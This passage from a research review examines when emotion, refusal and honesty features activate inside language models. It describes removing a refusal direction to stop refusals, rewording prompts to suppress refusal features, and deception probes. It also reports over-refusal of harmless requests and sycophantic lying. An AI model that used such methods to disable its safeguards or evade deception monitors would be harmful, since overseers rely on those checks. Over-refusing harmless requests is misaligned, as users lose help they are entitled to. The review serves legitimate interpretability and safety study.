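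*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports a compatible result from 200 generated responses. The input's emotion became harder to find at later positions in the response, and how much harder depended heavily on the emotion. It was still the best match for 85% of responses to grateful messages and 75% of responses to hopeful ones, but for only 10% of responses to furious messages and none to devastated ones. Good replies would probably show this pattern, since an assistant can share a user's gratitude but shouldn't respond angrily to a furious message.

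The emotion vectors also track whichever character the text is referring to. When a text describes one friend as calm and another as upset, and later refers to the calm one as "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again on that word. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate, nearly perpendicular sets of directions for the speaker's emotion and for the other party's. But the same directions worked for the human, the Assistant and characters named only Person 1 and Person 2, and they found no set reserved for the Assistant. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the example of Claude writing a story, where the vectors follow the character's emotions during the story and may return to Claude's own at the end.

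Earlier context can still affect these local emotion representations. One test compared two prompts that described an anniversary party in identical words, after the user had said that things in their marriage had been either "really hard" or "really good". In later layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed slightly between the two prompts throughout the description of the party, and the difference became large at the colon before the reply. An emotion representation can also stay active for as long as its cause lasts. In a programming task with impossible requirements, the "desperate" vector's activation rose as repeated attempts failed and fell once a workaround passed the tests.

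Two results suggest that the Assistant character may bring a steady emotional baseline, whatever the topic. The "loving" vector rose on the colon before the reply in all eight of the prompts about differing tones, including one about a boring sales report and one about 3,000-year-old honey. Sofroniew and colleagues also compared the base model with the final one and found that post-training shifted the activity of the emotion vectors in much the same way on neutral questions as on upsetting ones (a correlation of 0.90). Vectors such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" became more active, and "playful" and "enthusiastic" less so. But both measurements come from a single token before the reply, so they are evidence that answers start from a similar state and don't show whether that state lasts through the answer.

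### The search for a constant emotional state

The emotion vectors came from stories in which the emotion was on display, so they might be the wrong tool for finding a mood in the background. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a second dataset for this purpose. Each dialogue began with a description of how a character felt, and the character then expressed the emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. They trained a classifier on activations from the character's turns to tell which of 15 emotions the description had assigned. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On held-out dialogues, the classifier did much better:

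| What the character does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues doubted that these figures were good evidence that the model keeps track of a character's mood even when nothing in the conversation calls for it, so they tested the classifier's directions on a large collection of natural documents. The passages that activated the directions most had little recognizable emotional content, and the activations were very weak. They suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues. They conclude that a constant emotional state, if the model has one, is either represented nonlinearly or stored implicitly in earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

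The doubt seems justified. The held-out dialogues came from the same generator as the training data, so any verbal habits that went with an assigned emotion would raise accuracy on both. Accuracy was also lowest on neutral topics, where the emotion had the least room to show in the text. It was still almost six times chance there, but the model could have looked up the description of the emotion, which remained in the context.

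The test on natural documents also has weaknesses. It examines the passages with the strongest activations, which works well for interpreting a triggered feature because its activation has clear peaks. A feature for a background mood should have moderate, even activation, so its highest peaks might well be noise. Few natural documents state a person's mood and then follow that person through pages of unrelated talk, so the collection may have contained little that would activate such a feature. A better test would use new dialogues from a different source and check whether the projection stays elevated on neutral tokens after the mood has been set.

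The search also used a classifier to look for states that differ between characters, which is a narrower target than an always-on feature. If the model represented the Assistant as equally calm in every conversation, that state would not help the classifier distinguish the 15 emotions, and subtracting the average over emotions would also remove it from the emotion vectors. The negative result is evidence against lasting moods that change from one conversation to the next, but it provides little evidence for or against a permanent temperament.

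In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) later replicated the extraction of emotion vectors in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction of variation among the vectors again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 for Claude. They did not repeat the search, steer the models, or test how long the vectors stay active. They found that the direction for pleasantness changes from layer to layer, even where the overall arrangement of the emotions stays the same. If Claude is similar, a search at one layer could miss a state that another layer represents along a different direction.

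### Recall through attention

The alternative that Sofroniew and colleagues favor is that the model retrieves an emotional state when it needs one. Attention makes this possible. At each token $s$, an attention component computes a key $k_s$, which works like a label, and a value $v_s$, which holds the content to pass on. Both remain available for the rest of the conversation. A later token $t$ computes a query $q_t$ and receives a weighted sum of the values so far. Leaving out a scaling constant,

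$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t}\alpha_{t,s}\,v_s, \qquad \alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s)}{\sum_{r \le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r)}$$

Suppose a user mentions that their dog has died, asks five questions about taxes, and then wants help with a note to the vet. Suppose also that the value vector at the word "died" has a component of 8 along a sadness direction. On a token in the tax answers, the attention weight on that word might be 0.01, which contributes 0.08, too little to matter. When the model begins the note, the weight might rise to 0.5 and the contribution to 4. The Assistant would be tactful about the dog at the start and end of the conversation, even though the sadness direction was barely active in between. The stored key and value persist throughout, but measuring activity on the tax tokens would not reveal them.

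The vector that becomes active again on the word "her" is the best direct evidence for this kind of recall. A preliminary check in *Many Are My Names* is also consistent with it, since deleting a single feature rarely changed the behavior associated with it. The paper explains that several latents may contribute to the same behavior, and that the model attends to the same information at more than one token, so it can rebuild at one position what the researchers removed at another.

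*From Encoding to Generation* measured where attention goes while a model writes. Words related to emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as other words in the user's message. That may just be because they tend to be informative, which could be tested by comparing them with equally informative neutral words. The user's message received only 5.8% of the attention, while the template tokens received 44.7%. Chat models seem to use template tokens to store conclusions about the conversation, so they could be retrieving an emotional state from those tokens. But attention weights alone don't show what information moves, and the first token in the text received another 34.8% even though it comes before any of the conversation.

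Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that the lack of a lasting state is a reason not to speak of emotions at all. They say that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and shifts motivation for the length of an episode. Claude, in their view, has only representations that influence its next words, as any other feature of the context would, and these don't produce a sustained change in how it weighs new information. Sofroniew and colleagues had already addressed this objection, suggesting that persistence may be the wrong standard for a system that can look up its own past at every step.

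Both sides accept that nobody has found a sustained state. But Goldenberg and Gross treat it as absent, and the evidence doesn't establish that. They also point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, which is true, but the attention weights can still change with the content. Researchers could measure whether an emotional passage alters those weights for hundreds of tokens afterward.

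Researchers could also test recall more directly by blocking attention to the tokens where a state was established, or by replacing those tokens' stored keys and values with ones from a different conversation. If the Assistant's later behavior changed, it had depended on recall. If it didn't change, the state had either spread to other tokens or never depended on the earlier ones. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Sofroniew and colleagues report such an experiment.

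Recall can also fail in a way that constant activity would not, because attention must keep finding the right tokens among a growing number of others. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models played characters assigned in a system prompt less faithfully within a few turns, as their attention to the prompt weakened. The default Assistant is better protected because the markers that signal it recur on every turn. A disposition to refuse or to be honest could work the same way. It might leave no trace on most tokens and still be available at each reply, in which case a low firing frequency would not mean that the disposition had lapsed.

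## When refusal features are active

Researchers have measured refusal more directly than any other safety-relevant disposition. Most refusal features are much more active on harmful requests than on ordinary ones, mainly on a few tokens around the start of the reply. Their activity on ordinary requests is harder to establish because the usual method for finding these features subtracts it.

### The refusal direction

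The standard method for finding a refusal direction comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which covers 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations on the template tokens between the instruction and the reply. For each combination of layer and token, they computed a candidate direction by subtracting the mean activation for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best while changing other behavior little. Removing this direction from the models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits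 of yoga because this "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The name "refusal direction" describes what the vector does when someone adds or removes it. Arditi and colleagues say the vector could equally represent harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

### Its level on ordinary requests

Arditi and colleagues measured how strongly the refusal direction is present without steering by comparing 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused with 128 harmless ones that it answered. On the last token before the reply, the activation's cosine similarity with the direction was very high for the harmful instructions and much lower for the harmless ones. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difference in two other chat models.

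Part of this gap follows from the definition. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one, then

$$\mu\cdot\hat r - \nu\cdot\hat r = \|r\|$$

On the prompts that produced the direction, the average harmful projection therefore has to exceed the average harmless one. Arditi and colleagues tested new prompts and showed that the gap is general. But the subtraction removes any level the two sets share, so average projections of 9 and 1 give a difference vector of the same length as averages of 48 and 40. An ordinary request would contain almost no refusal signal in the first case, while in the second the direction would always be active and the model would have to respond to a modest rise above a high baseline. The Qwen result looks more like 9 and 1, since projections of 48 and 40 on activations of similar length would have given nearly equal cosine similarities.

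That result comes from one small model, one token and one set of everyday instructions, so the baseline could be higher elsewhere. Activation also depends on more than harmful content. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that the format of the answer affects whether the refusal signal builds up on questions about hazardous subjects.

### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to separate the signals for harmfulness and refusal, which normally occur together. They examined the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token before the reply. At each token, they located one cluster of activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that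 it accepted. Then they checked which cluster the activations for the mistakes were closer to.

On the last token of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model went on to accept were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it went on to refuse were closer to the harmless cluster. On the last template token, these mistakes grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse. The activations thus shift from tracking the request to tracking the response within a few tokens. Zhao and colleagues found the harmfulness pattern only on the last token of the instruction, and not at the neighboring positions they checked, so this signal, as they measured it, can be very brief.

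A steering test supports the distinction. After a harmless instruction, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A commenter on their forum post objected that a model steered toward refusal should decline to answer. The reply was that the direction mainly elicits words that express refusal, and that "No" is such a word here. If so, a high projection on the refusal direction may show only that the model is about to produce such words, not that it has decided to withhold help.

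How separate the two signals look also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are most similar around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. At layer 27, plainly harmful prompts activated both directions and benign prompts activated neither. When an attack succeeded, at least one of the two signals was weak before the reply began.

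Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned models to activate both directions together on harmful requests, and penalized any positive projection onto either direction on harmless ones. The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell to less than a quarter of its original level, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. The improvement therefore came from triggering the features more reliably, rather than keeping them constantly active.

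### From particular harms to "harmful request" features

Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how one general signal can respond to many different dangers. The model refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because the mixture produces a toxic gas, but it will write one for either product alone. The model therefore has to combine the two words before it can detect the danger.

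Lindsey and colleagues traced refusals of 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that were consistently influential. They followed the connections between features and identified two levels. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in hacking, are active mostly on the kind of documents used in pretraining. These features activate general "harmful request" features, which respond to many kinds of harm but mainly in conversations, when the human asks for something inappropriate. These general features then activate refusal features deeper in the model.

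Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them. This account fits both where the features are active and how scarce refusal features are in dictionaries trained without conversations. But both observations come from a finished model, so they don't show the connections forming. The forum post *base llms refuse too* complicates the account by reporting that some base models also decline requests. A commenter suggests that the pretraining text already contains chatbot output. Fine-tuning may therefore strengthen and extend an existing tendency.

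A "harmful request" feature requires both a dialogue and a harmful request to be active. The reward-model-bias feature required only the dialogue, and the lower-level features require only harmful content. For example, a feature for hacking could be active while the model reads a news report about a data breach, even when nobody has made a request. Zhao and colleagues' post describes a similar division in open models, where directions for harmfulness differ between risk categories and directions for refusal are more consistent.

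Even if dozens of features contribute to refusal, one direction can control it. A difference of means averages over all the harmful prompts in the sample, so it captures what the contributing features have in common, and removing this shared part can weaken them all at once. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) instead computes a separate direction for each category of request that calls for non-compliance and compares the sparse autoencoder latents behind them. A single refusal direction is probably best understood as a summary of a group of features, and a low projection onto it doesn't prove that every feature in the group is inactive.

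### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the chat format pushes "can't answer" features toward activation in every conversation. If the model represents refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety along the same direction, the chat format might also raise the safety signal on ordinary requests.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured how much these two kinds of refusal have in common. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or unsupported, and another asks for something real but sensitive. The other two are controls, changed only enough that the model should answer them. Son and colleagues kept only sets on which all six models behaved as intended, so the data contain few borderline cases.

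For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a part along the line midway between the two and a perpendicular remainder, and report that the shared part has a length of 0.92 to 0.95. This is the same finding in another form. For two directions of length one with cosine similarity $c$, the shared part always has length

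$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}$$

which is 0.92 when $c$ is 0.70 and 0.95 when $c$ is 0.79.

They then trained a probe on each kind of refusal and tested it on both. Guessing would be right half of the time.

| Training data for the probe | Accuracy on safety refusals | Accuracy on ignorance refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals and their controls | 82–86% | 80–86% |
| Ignorance refusals and their controls | 58–63% | 95–96% |

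A probe trained on safety refusals works almost equally well on safety and ignorance refusals, while one trained on ignorance refusals hardly works on safety refusals. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, and that the decision to refuse forms first, with the specific reason added in the model's last layers. The ignorance probe's very high accuracy on ignorance refusals suggests a simpler partial explanation for the asymmetry. Most ignorance prompts name something that doesn't exist, so a probe can succeed on them by detecting an unfamiliar name, but this doesn't help it with a request for a real person's private records.

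A default "can't answer" signal could raise the baseline of the safety-refusal direction, though this is an inference that Son and colleagues did not test. With a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the two directions, a component of 4 along the ignorance direction would contribute 3 along the safety direction. Their method would miss any such contribution that the refused prompts and the controls share.

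The effect may be small or absent. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, familiar topics inhibit the "can't answer" features, so these features contribute nothing in most conversations. A raised baseline would be more likely on questions about obscure people or books. The two findings also come from different models, and small open models may not have "can't answer" features that are active by default. However, one side result suggests that safety refusals and ignorance refusals interact. When Son and colleagues trained models on safety refusals and then on ignorance refusals, the models refused unsafe requests at high rates but lost much of their general ability and answered fewer factual questions correctly.

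A direct test would measure the raw projection onto the safety-refusal direction for harmless questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects, with and without the chat format. If the inference is right, the projection should be highest for unfamiliar subjects in the chat format. Adding an invented name to a borderline request should also make the model more likely to refuse it.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

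A feature that triggers refusal can activate on the wrong content. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a forum post, describes a prompt about hugging where the feature that most influenced the refusal was one for sexual content. The refusal circuit may have been working normally, but from an incorrect representation of the prompt.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether three open chat models internally confuse harmless prompts with malicious ones. They trained probes to distinguish 100 malicious prompts from 100 benign ones, then applied the probes to 100 harmless prompts of a kind that models often refuse. The probes classified these much as they classified the malicious ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer of one model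 into likely next words. Benign prompts gave words such as "sure" and "glad", malicious prompts gave "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the wrongly refused prompts gave some of each.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models they studied fail to tell wrongly refused harmless requests from malicious ones. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, who found that models internally represent wrongly refused requests as harmless. The choice of token may explain the difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues read the last token of the input, and if that was a template token, their probes may have detected the coming refusal instead of a judgment of harm. Their malicious and benign prompts also came from different datasets, so the probes could have relied on differences in style.

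If a model refuses a harmless request because it misjudged the request as harmful, it needs a better representation of harm. If it judged the request correctly and refused anyway, a monitor can use that correct judgment. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal and report that it was especially good at identifying wrongly refused requests. More active refusal features also don't guarantee that a model will better distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. One defense that Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested reduced the success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B to about 5%, but the model then refused 76% of the harmless requests in their over-refusal test.

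### Safety features that stay silent

The opposite error is a safety feature that stays inactive on a harmful request. In one case Lindsey and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku began a dangerous answer because it had not connected the subject with what the user was asking it to do. When the subject became explicit, the two most relevant features reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength on a plainly worded version of the request. The "harmful request" features became active after the model restated the request in its own words, and at the start of the next sentence the model declined to continue.

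*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) points out that a feature can be inactive for two reasons. Either the input doesn't drive it, or the input does drive it but other active features suppress it, as happens to the "can't answer" features on familiar topics. A probe or a list of active features would not distinguish the two cases, although only the suppressed feature would become active if the inhibition weakened.

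Swain and Dutta separately estimated how strongly the text drives each feature and how strongly other features inhibit it, whether or not it is active. They also measured how often refusals disappeared when they switched off a feature on prompts where it was active. In five small open models, they found individual features on which refusal depended heavily. When rewording led a model to comply with a request it had refused, inhibition of the highest-ranked features rose two- to fourfold and their activity fell by up to 80%. Strengthening the inhibition without changing the prompt also made refusal less likely. This is better evidence that inhibition reduces refusal, because rewording changes the prompt in many other ways.

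One weakness of the ranking is that a feature with little drive and little inhibition can also rank high. The ranking multiplies drive by inhibition after measuring each relative to the average, and the product of two below-average values is positive.

Prakash and colleagues describe a third kind of inactivity. They searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sparse autoencoder latents that refusal depends on. Of those they selected, 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of the 110 in Llama were inactive on the harmful prompts. But the models still refused many of the prompts unless the researchers disabled these latents along with the active ones. Some latents are probably backups that become active only when others stop working.

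The backups might not all be safety features. Most of the selected latents have automatic labels about programming or punctuation, and disabling many latents at once can disrupt a model in ways unrelated to refusal. With this kind of redundancy, though, how often a latent fires would be a poor measure of its importance, because a backup could help make the model's refusals reliable without being active on any of a million harmful prompts.

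### Refusal signals during the answer

Even an accurate refusal signal may not last. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, so training can produce refusals without changing much of what comes later. Consistent with this, *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models that almost always refused a harmful request at the outset rarely stopped once they had begun a harmful answer.

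How a model was trained affects when its refusal features are active. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly models suppress the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Presenting the training examples in a staged order raised average suppression at positions 20 to 100 to 9.0, from 3.3 with the standard procedure. These figures describe output probabilities, so they don't show whether a refusal feature stayed active or the model learned many separate ways to avoid unsafe text.

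A model's internal harm signal can become active after the model has started answering. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response and found that this signal was active while models wrote harmful content, even when it had not been active for the request. In most such cases the refusal signal also returned, but only after the model had started answering.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that this recognition is much easier to read on the header tokens that normally open the Assistant's turn than on the last ordinary token of a response. They inserted the header every 25 tokens into benign and harmful responses. A linear probe on the header tokens distinguished the two with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The header signal remained usable after 2,500 tokens and rarely caused false alarms on mathematics, coding and general-knowledge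 questions. Inserting the header also made most well-aligned models stop and refuse.

Averaging could reconcile Chua and colleagues' result with the weak signal on ordinary tokens. If each token carried a signal of 1 with random noise of 3, the signal would be hard to detect from a single token. Averaging over 32 tokens would reduce the noise to about 0.5 if it were independent across tokens. The noise in real text is not independent, so the gain would be smaller, but a faint signal on every token could still become clear in the average.

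The header result is consistent with recall through attention. The harmful text is already in the context when the header appears, so the model need not have stored a judgment continuously. The probes became more accurate as the responses grew longer, as expected if they depended on the amount of harmful text.

### Refusal during reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives a refusal signal much longer to build up or fade. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether refusal is determined before the reasoning starts. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed more than answers to the same prompt in general, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

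The researchers then looked more closely at the 32 prompts per model where the chain of thought most affected whether the model refused. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning, the first sentence often settled the outcome, and of two openings with almost the same meaning, one could lead to consistent refusal and the other to consistent compliance. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome was settled more gradually. These prompts are not representative, because the researchers deliberately excluded those that a model always refused or always answered.

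In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a probe to estimate the probability of refusal, or refusal score, from the activation at each token. On harmful prompts, the score rose and then stayed high through much of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, it fell sharply on the last few tokens, where a fixed marker closes the reasoning, but better-aligned models showed little or no drop. The marker alone can't be the cause, because the same tokens produced no drop on benign prompts. Yin and colleagues traced the drop to a small set of attention components that lower the refusal score. Switching off 3% of them reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

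In these models, a persistent refusal signal did not guarantee a refusal. The signal's average over the whole chain of thought would have been similar in a model that refused and one that complied. However, Yin and colleagues trained the probe on the final tokens of refusals and ordinary responses, so a high score midway through the reasoning might partly reflect discussion of harm rather than a tendency to refuse.

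The refusal signal can also be weak at the start of the reasoning. *First Token Matters* (2026) describes how words such as "Okay" become the most likely opening in the deepest layers, overriding safety representations until the reasoning is under way. This happened whether or not the model went on to give a harmful answer, so a weak refusal signal on the first token may mean only that the model is about to start reasoning in its usual way.

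Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered a small reasoning model away from refusing, let it write a new chain of thought, and then removed the steering. The new text alone preserved about half of the effect. Refusal in such a model can thus outlast the activations that first produced it, because every later token can attend to the reasoning already written.

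## When honesty and truth features are active

Refusal features are fairly easy to test because anyone can see whether a model has refused. Honesty features are harder to test because the term "honesty feature" might mean one that represents whether a statement is true, whether the speaker intends to deceive, or whether the speaking character has an honest disposition. Only a feature for an honest disposition would naturally be active all the time, and researchers have measured that kind least.

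### Truth, intent and character

Someone can be honest but wrong, or say something true by accident while trying to lie. According to *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper, insincere speech is usually dishonest, but not being insincere isn't enough to make someone honest.

The directions for honesty and dishonesty in models are also only partly opposed. *ORBIT* (2026) computes steering vectors for 13 traits. For deception, it contrasts an instruction to mislead with an instruction to be completely honest. The deception and dishonesty vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.76. The honesty and dishonesty vectors have a cosine similarity of about −0.52, whereas exact opposites would have −1. An activation with no dishonesty component can therefore have a large honesty component or none, and a low score on a deception probe is not evidence that an honesty feature is active.

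Constant activity would also mean something different for each kind of feature. If the model represents the Assistant as honest, a trait feature might stay active while it writes a haiku or fixes a bug. A deception direction that was active on every input would more likely be mislabeled than a sign of constant lying. A truth direction can't be positive on every statement and still separate true from false. Suppose that $y$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and that the projection onto the truth direction is roughly

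$$p = m + s\,y$$

Here $m$ is the level that all statements share, and $s$ is how far truth or falsehood moves the projection from it. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the mean is $m$ and the variance is $s^2$. A threshold at $m$ gives a firing frequency of 50%, even though the truth of every statement can be read from the projection. For a truth direction, $s$ is the quantity that might persist. If $s$ changes sign, true statements project lower than false ones.

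### Factuality that reverses during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues measured this gap in Gemma 3 27B, using yes/no questions with known answers. They put each question to the model twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation on the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not give. They then fitted a linear classifier on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and non-factual answers, the margin is

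$$\text{margin} = \sum_{q}\big(\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\big)$$

In the notation above, each question contributes about $2s$, and the shared level $m$ cancels. A negative margin means the classifier scores the wrong answers as more factual overall.

In the first test's short prompt, the user declares that today is "opposite day". The model agrees by saying it is not opposite day, then answers two sample questions wrongly. After this prompt, the margin on new science questions was negative. A direction fitted to ethical questions reversed too, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

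Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the classifier had learned which answer the model is supposed to give. Post-training rewards factual answers, so the expected answer and the factual one are nearly always the same in ordinary use, but they differ under the opposite-day prompt. They therefore retrained the classifier on generic questions with and without that prompt, labeling the answers by fact in both cases. A direction that classifies answers correctly across this mixture can't simply depend on which answer the prompt calls for.

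They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declares itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation.

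Gemma's answers changed along with its representations. The table shows how often it answered correctly:

| Questions | No earlier context | After opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
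| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Because answers and representations changed together, the retrained direction may still partly track what the model would say rather than what is true. Opposite day is only one way to separate the two. The "correct" answers about consciousness are also debatable, so the chakras result is more convincing than the consciousness result.

Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-playing rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The margin swung back and forth as the speakers alternated, which would be odd if it reflected the model's beliefs. In the chakras conversation, adding a turn in which the model criticizes its earlier replies also moved the margin part of the way back.

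Fiction had a much weaker effect. When the model wrote a requested story about a civilization inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. This fits the role-playing account, because a narrator does not assert what the characters believe. Assistant-trait features behave similarly, mostly staying on in role-play and switching off in requested stories. But the sample is only two stories and a few conversations, and they differ in more than how openly fictional they are.

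The effect of steering can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, on the token before the answer, that predicts whether the model will say "Yes". Adding it made "Yes" more likely without earlier context, but less likely after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, it worked roughly as it did without context. Steering that works in a short prompt may therefore not work the same way in a long one. The experiment doesn't show that the factuality direction causes anything, because the direction tested here comes from a different token.

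The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. If that trend continues, reversals would be a bigger problem in larger models.

### One truth direction or many

Factual questions are also only one kind of test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B for five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but the probes did barely better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55.

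The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's expectation and counted as the lie. On these reversed cases, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUC near 0, and one that tracked expectations would have an AUC near 1. A result near 0.5 could mean that the probes mix the two or detect neither.

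A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, so there is a general truth direction. But it may have little influence on the model's answers. Ying and colleagues found that, in Llama 3.1 8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly improved the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction slightly reduced it.

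### What post-training keeps and what it changes

If pretraining creates the truth direction, it should be present in ordinary text, not only in conversations. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by moving directions between three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and the final Instruct model. They computed each version's truth direction as the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements.

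The base and Instruct models had very similar truth directions. Du and colleagues used the directions as probes, trained on five sets of statements and tested on a sixth. On the Instruct model, the base model's probe came within four percentage points of the accuracy of the Instruct model's own probe on every set, and was more accurate on three of the six. The base model's direction was also about as good as the Instruct model's own at flipping the Instruct model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". Tests on Mistral 7B gave similar results.

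Refusal directions behaved differently. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused when the researchers removed a refusal direction for harmful requests or added it for harmless ones. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't".

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
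| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Model fine-tuned on example conversations | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model, but the intermediate model's refusal direction had a large effect. Du and colleagues conclude that pretraining mostly establishes the truth direction, whereas post-training changes the refusal direction. This helps explain why requests in conversations trigger refusal features, while truth can be read from plain statements.

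The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. The base model refused only 21% of the harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent dangerous subject matter. Adding the base model's direction to the intermediate model, which had completed the first stage of post-training, also still made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

Post-training also affects how models represent truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies, which are false statements made to please a user, with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Du and colleagues tested simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and none of their tests gave the model a reason to lie. Post-training therefore leaves the representation of plain facts nearly unchanged, but seems to move the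 representation of sycophantic lies away from it.

### How deception probes set their threshold

A deception probe is meant to detect a feature triggered by the intent to mislead. The best-known design comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and others. They gave the model the same factual statement under two instructions, to pretend to be an honest person or to pretend to be a dishonest one, and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two cases. Because the statement is the same in both cases, the probe can't distinguish them by whether the statement is true.

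*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B and set the threshold so that only 1% of 1,000 control samples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, scored above it. At that threshold, the probe caught 86.7% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios. Its AUC was 0.963.

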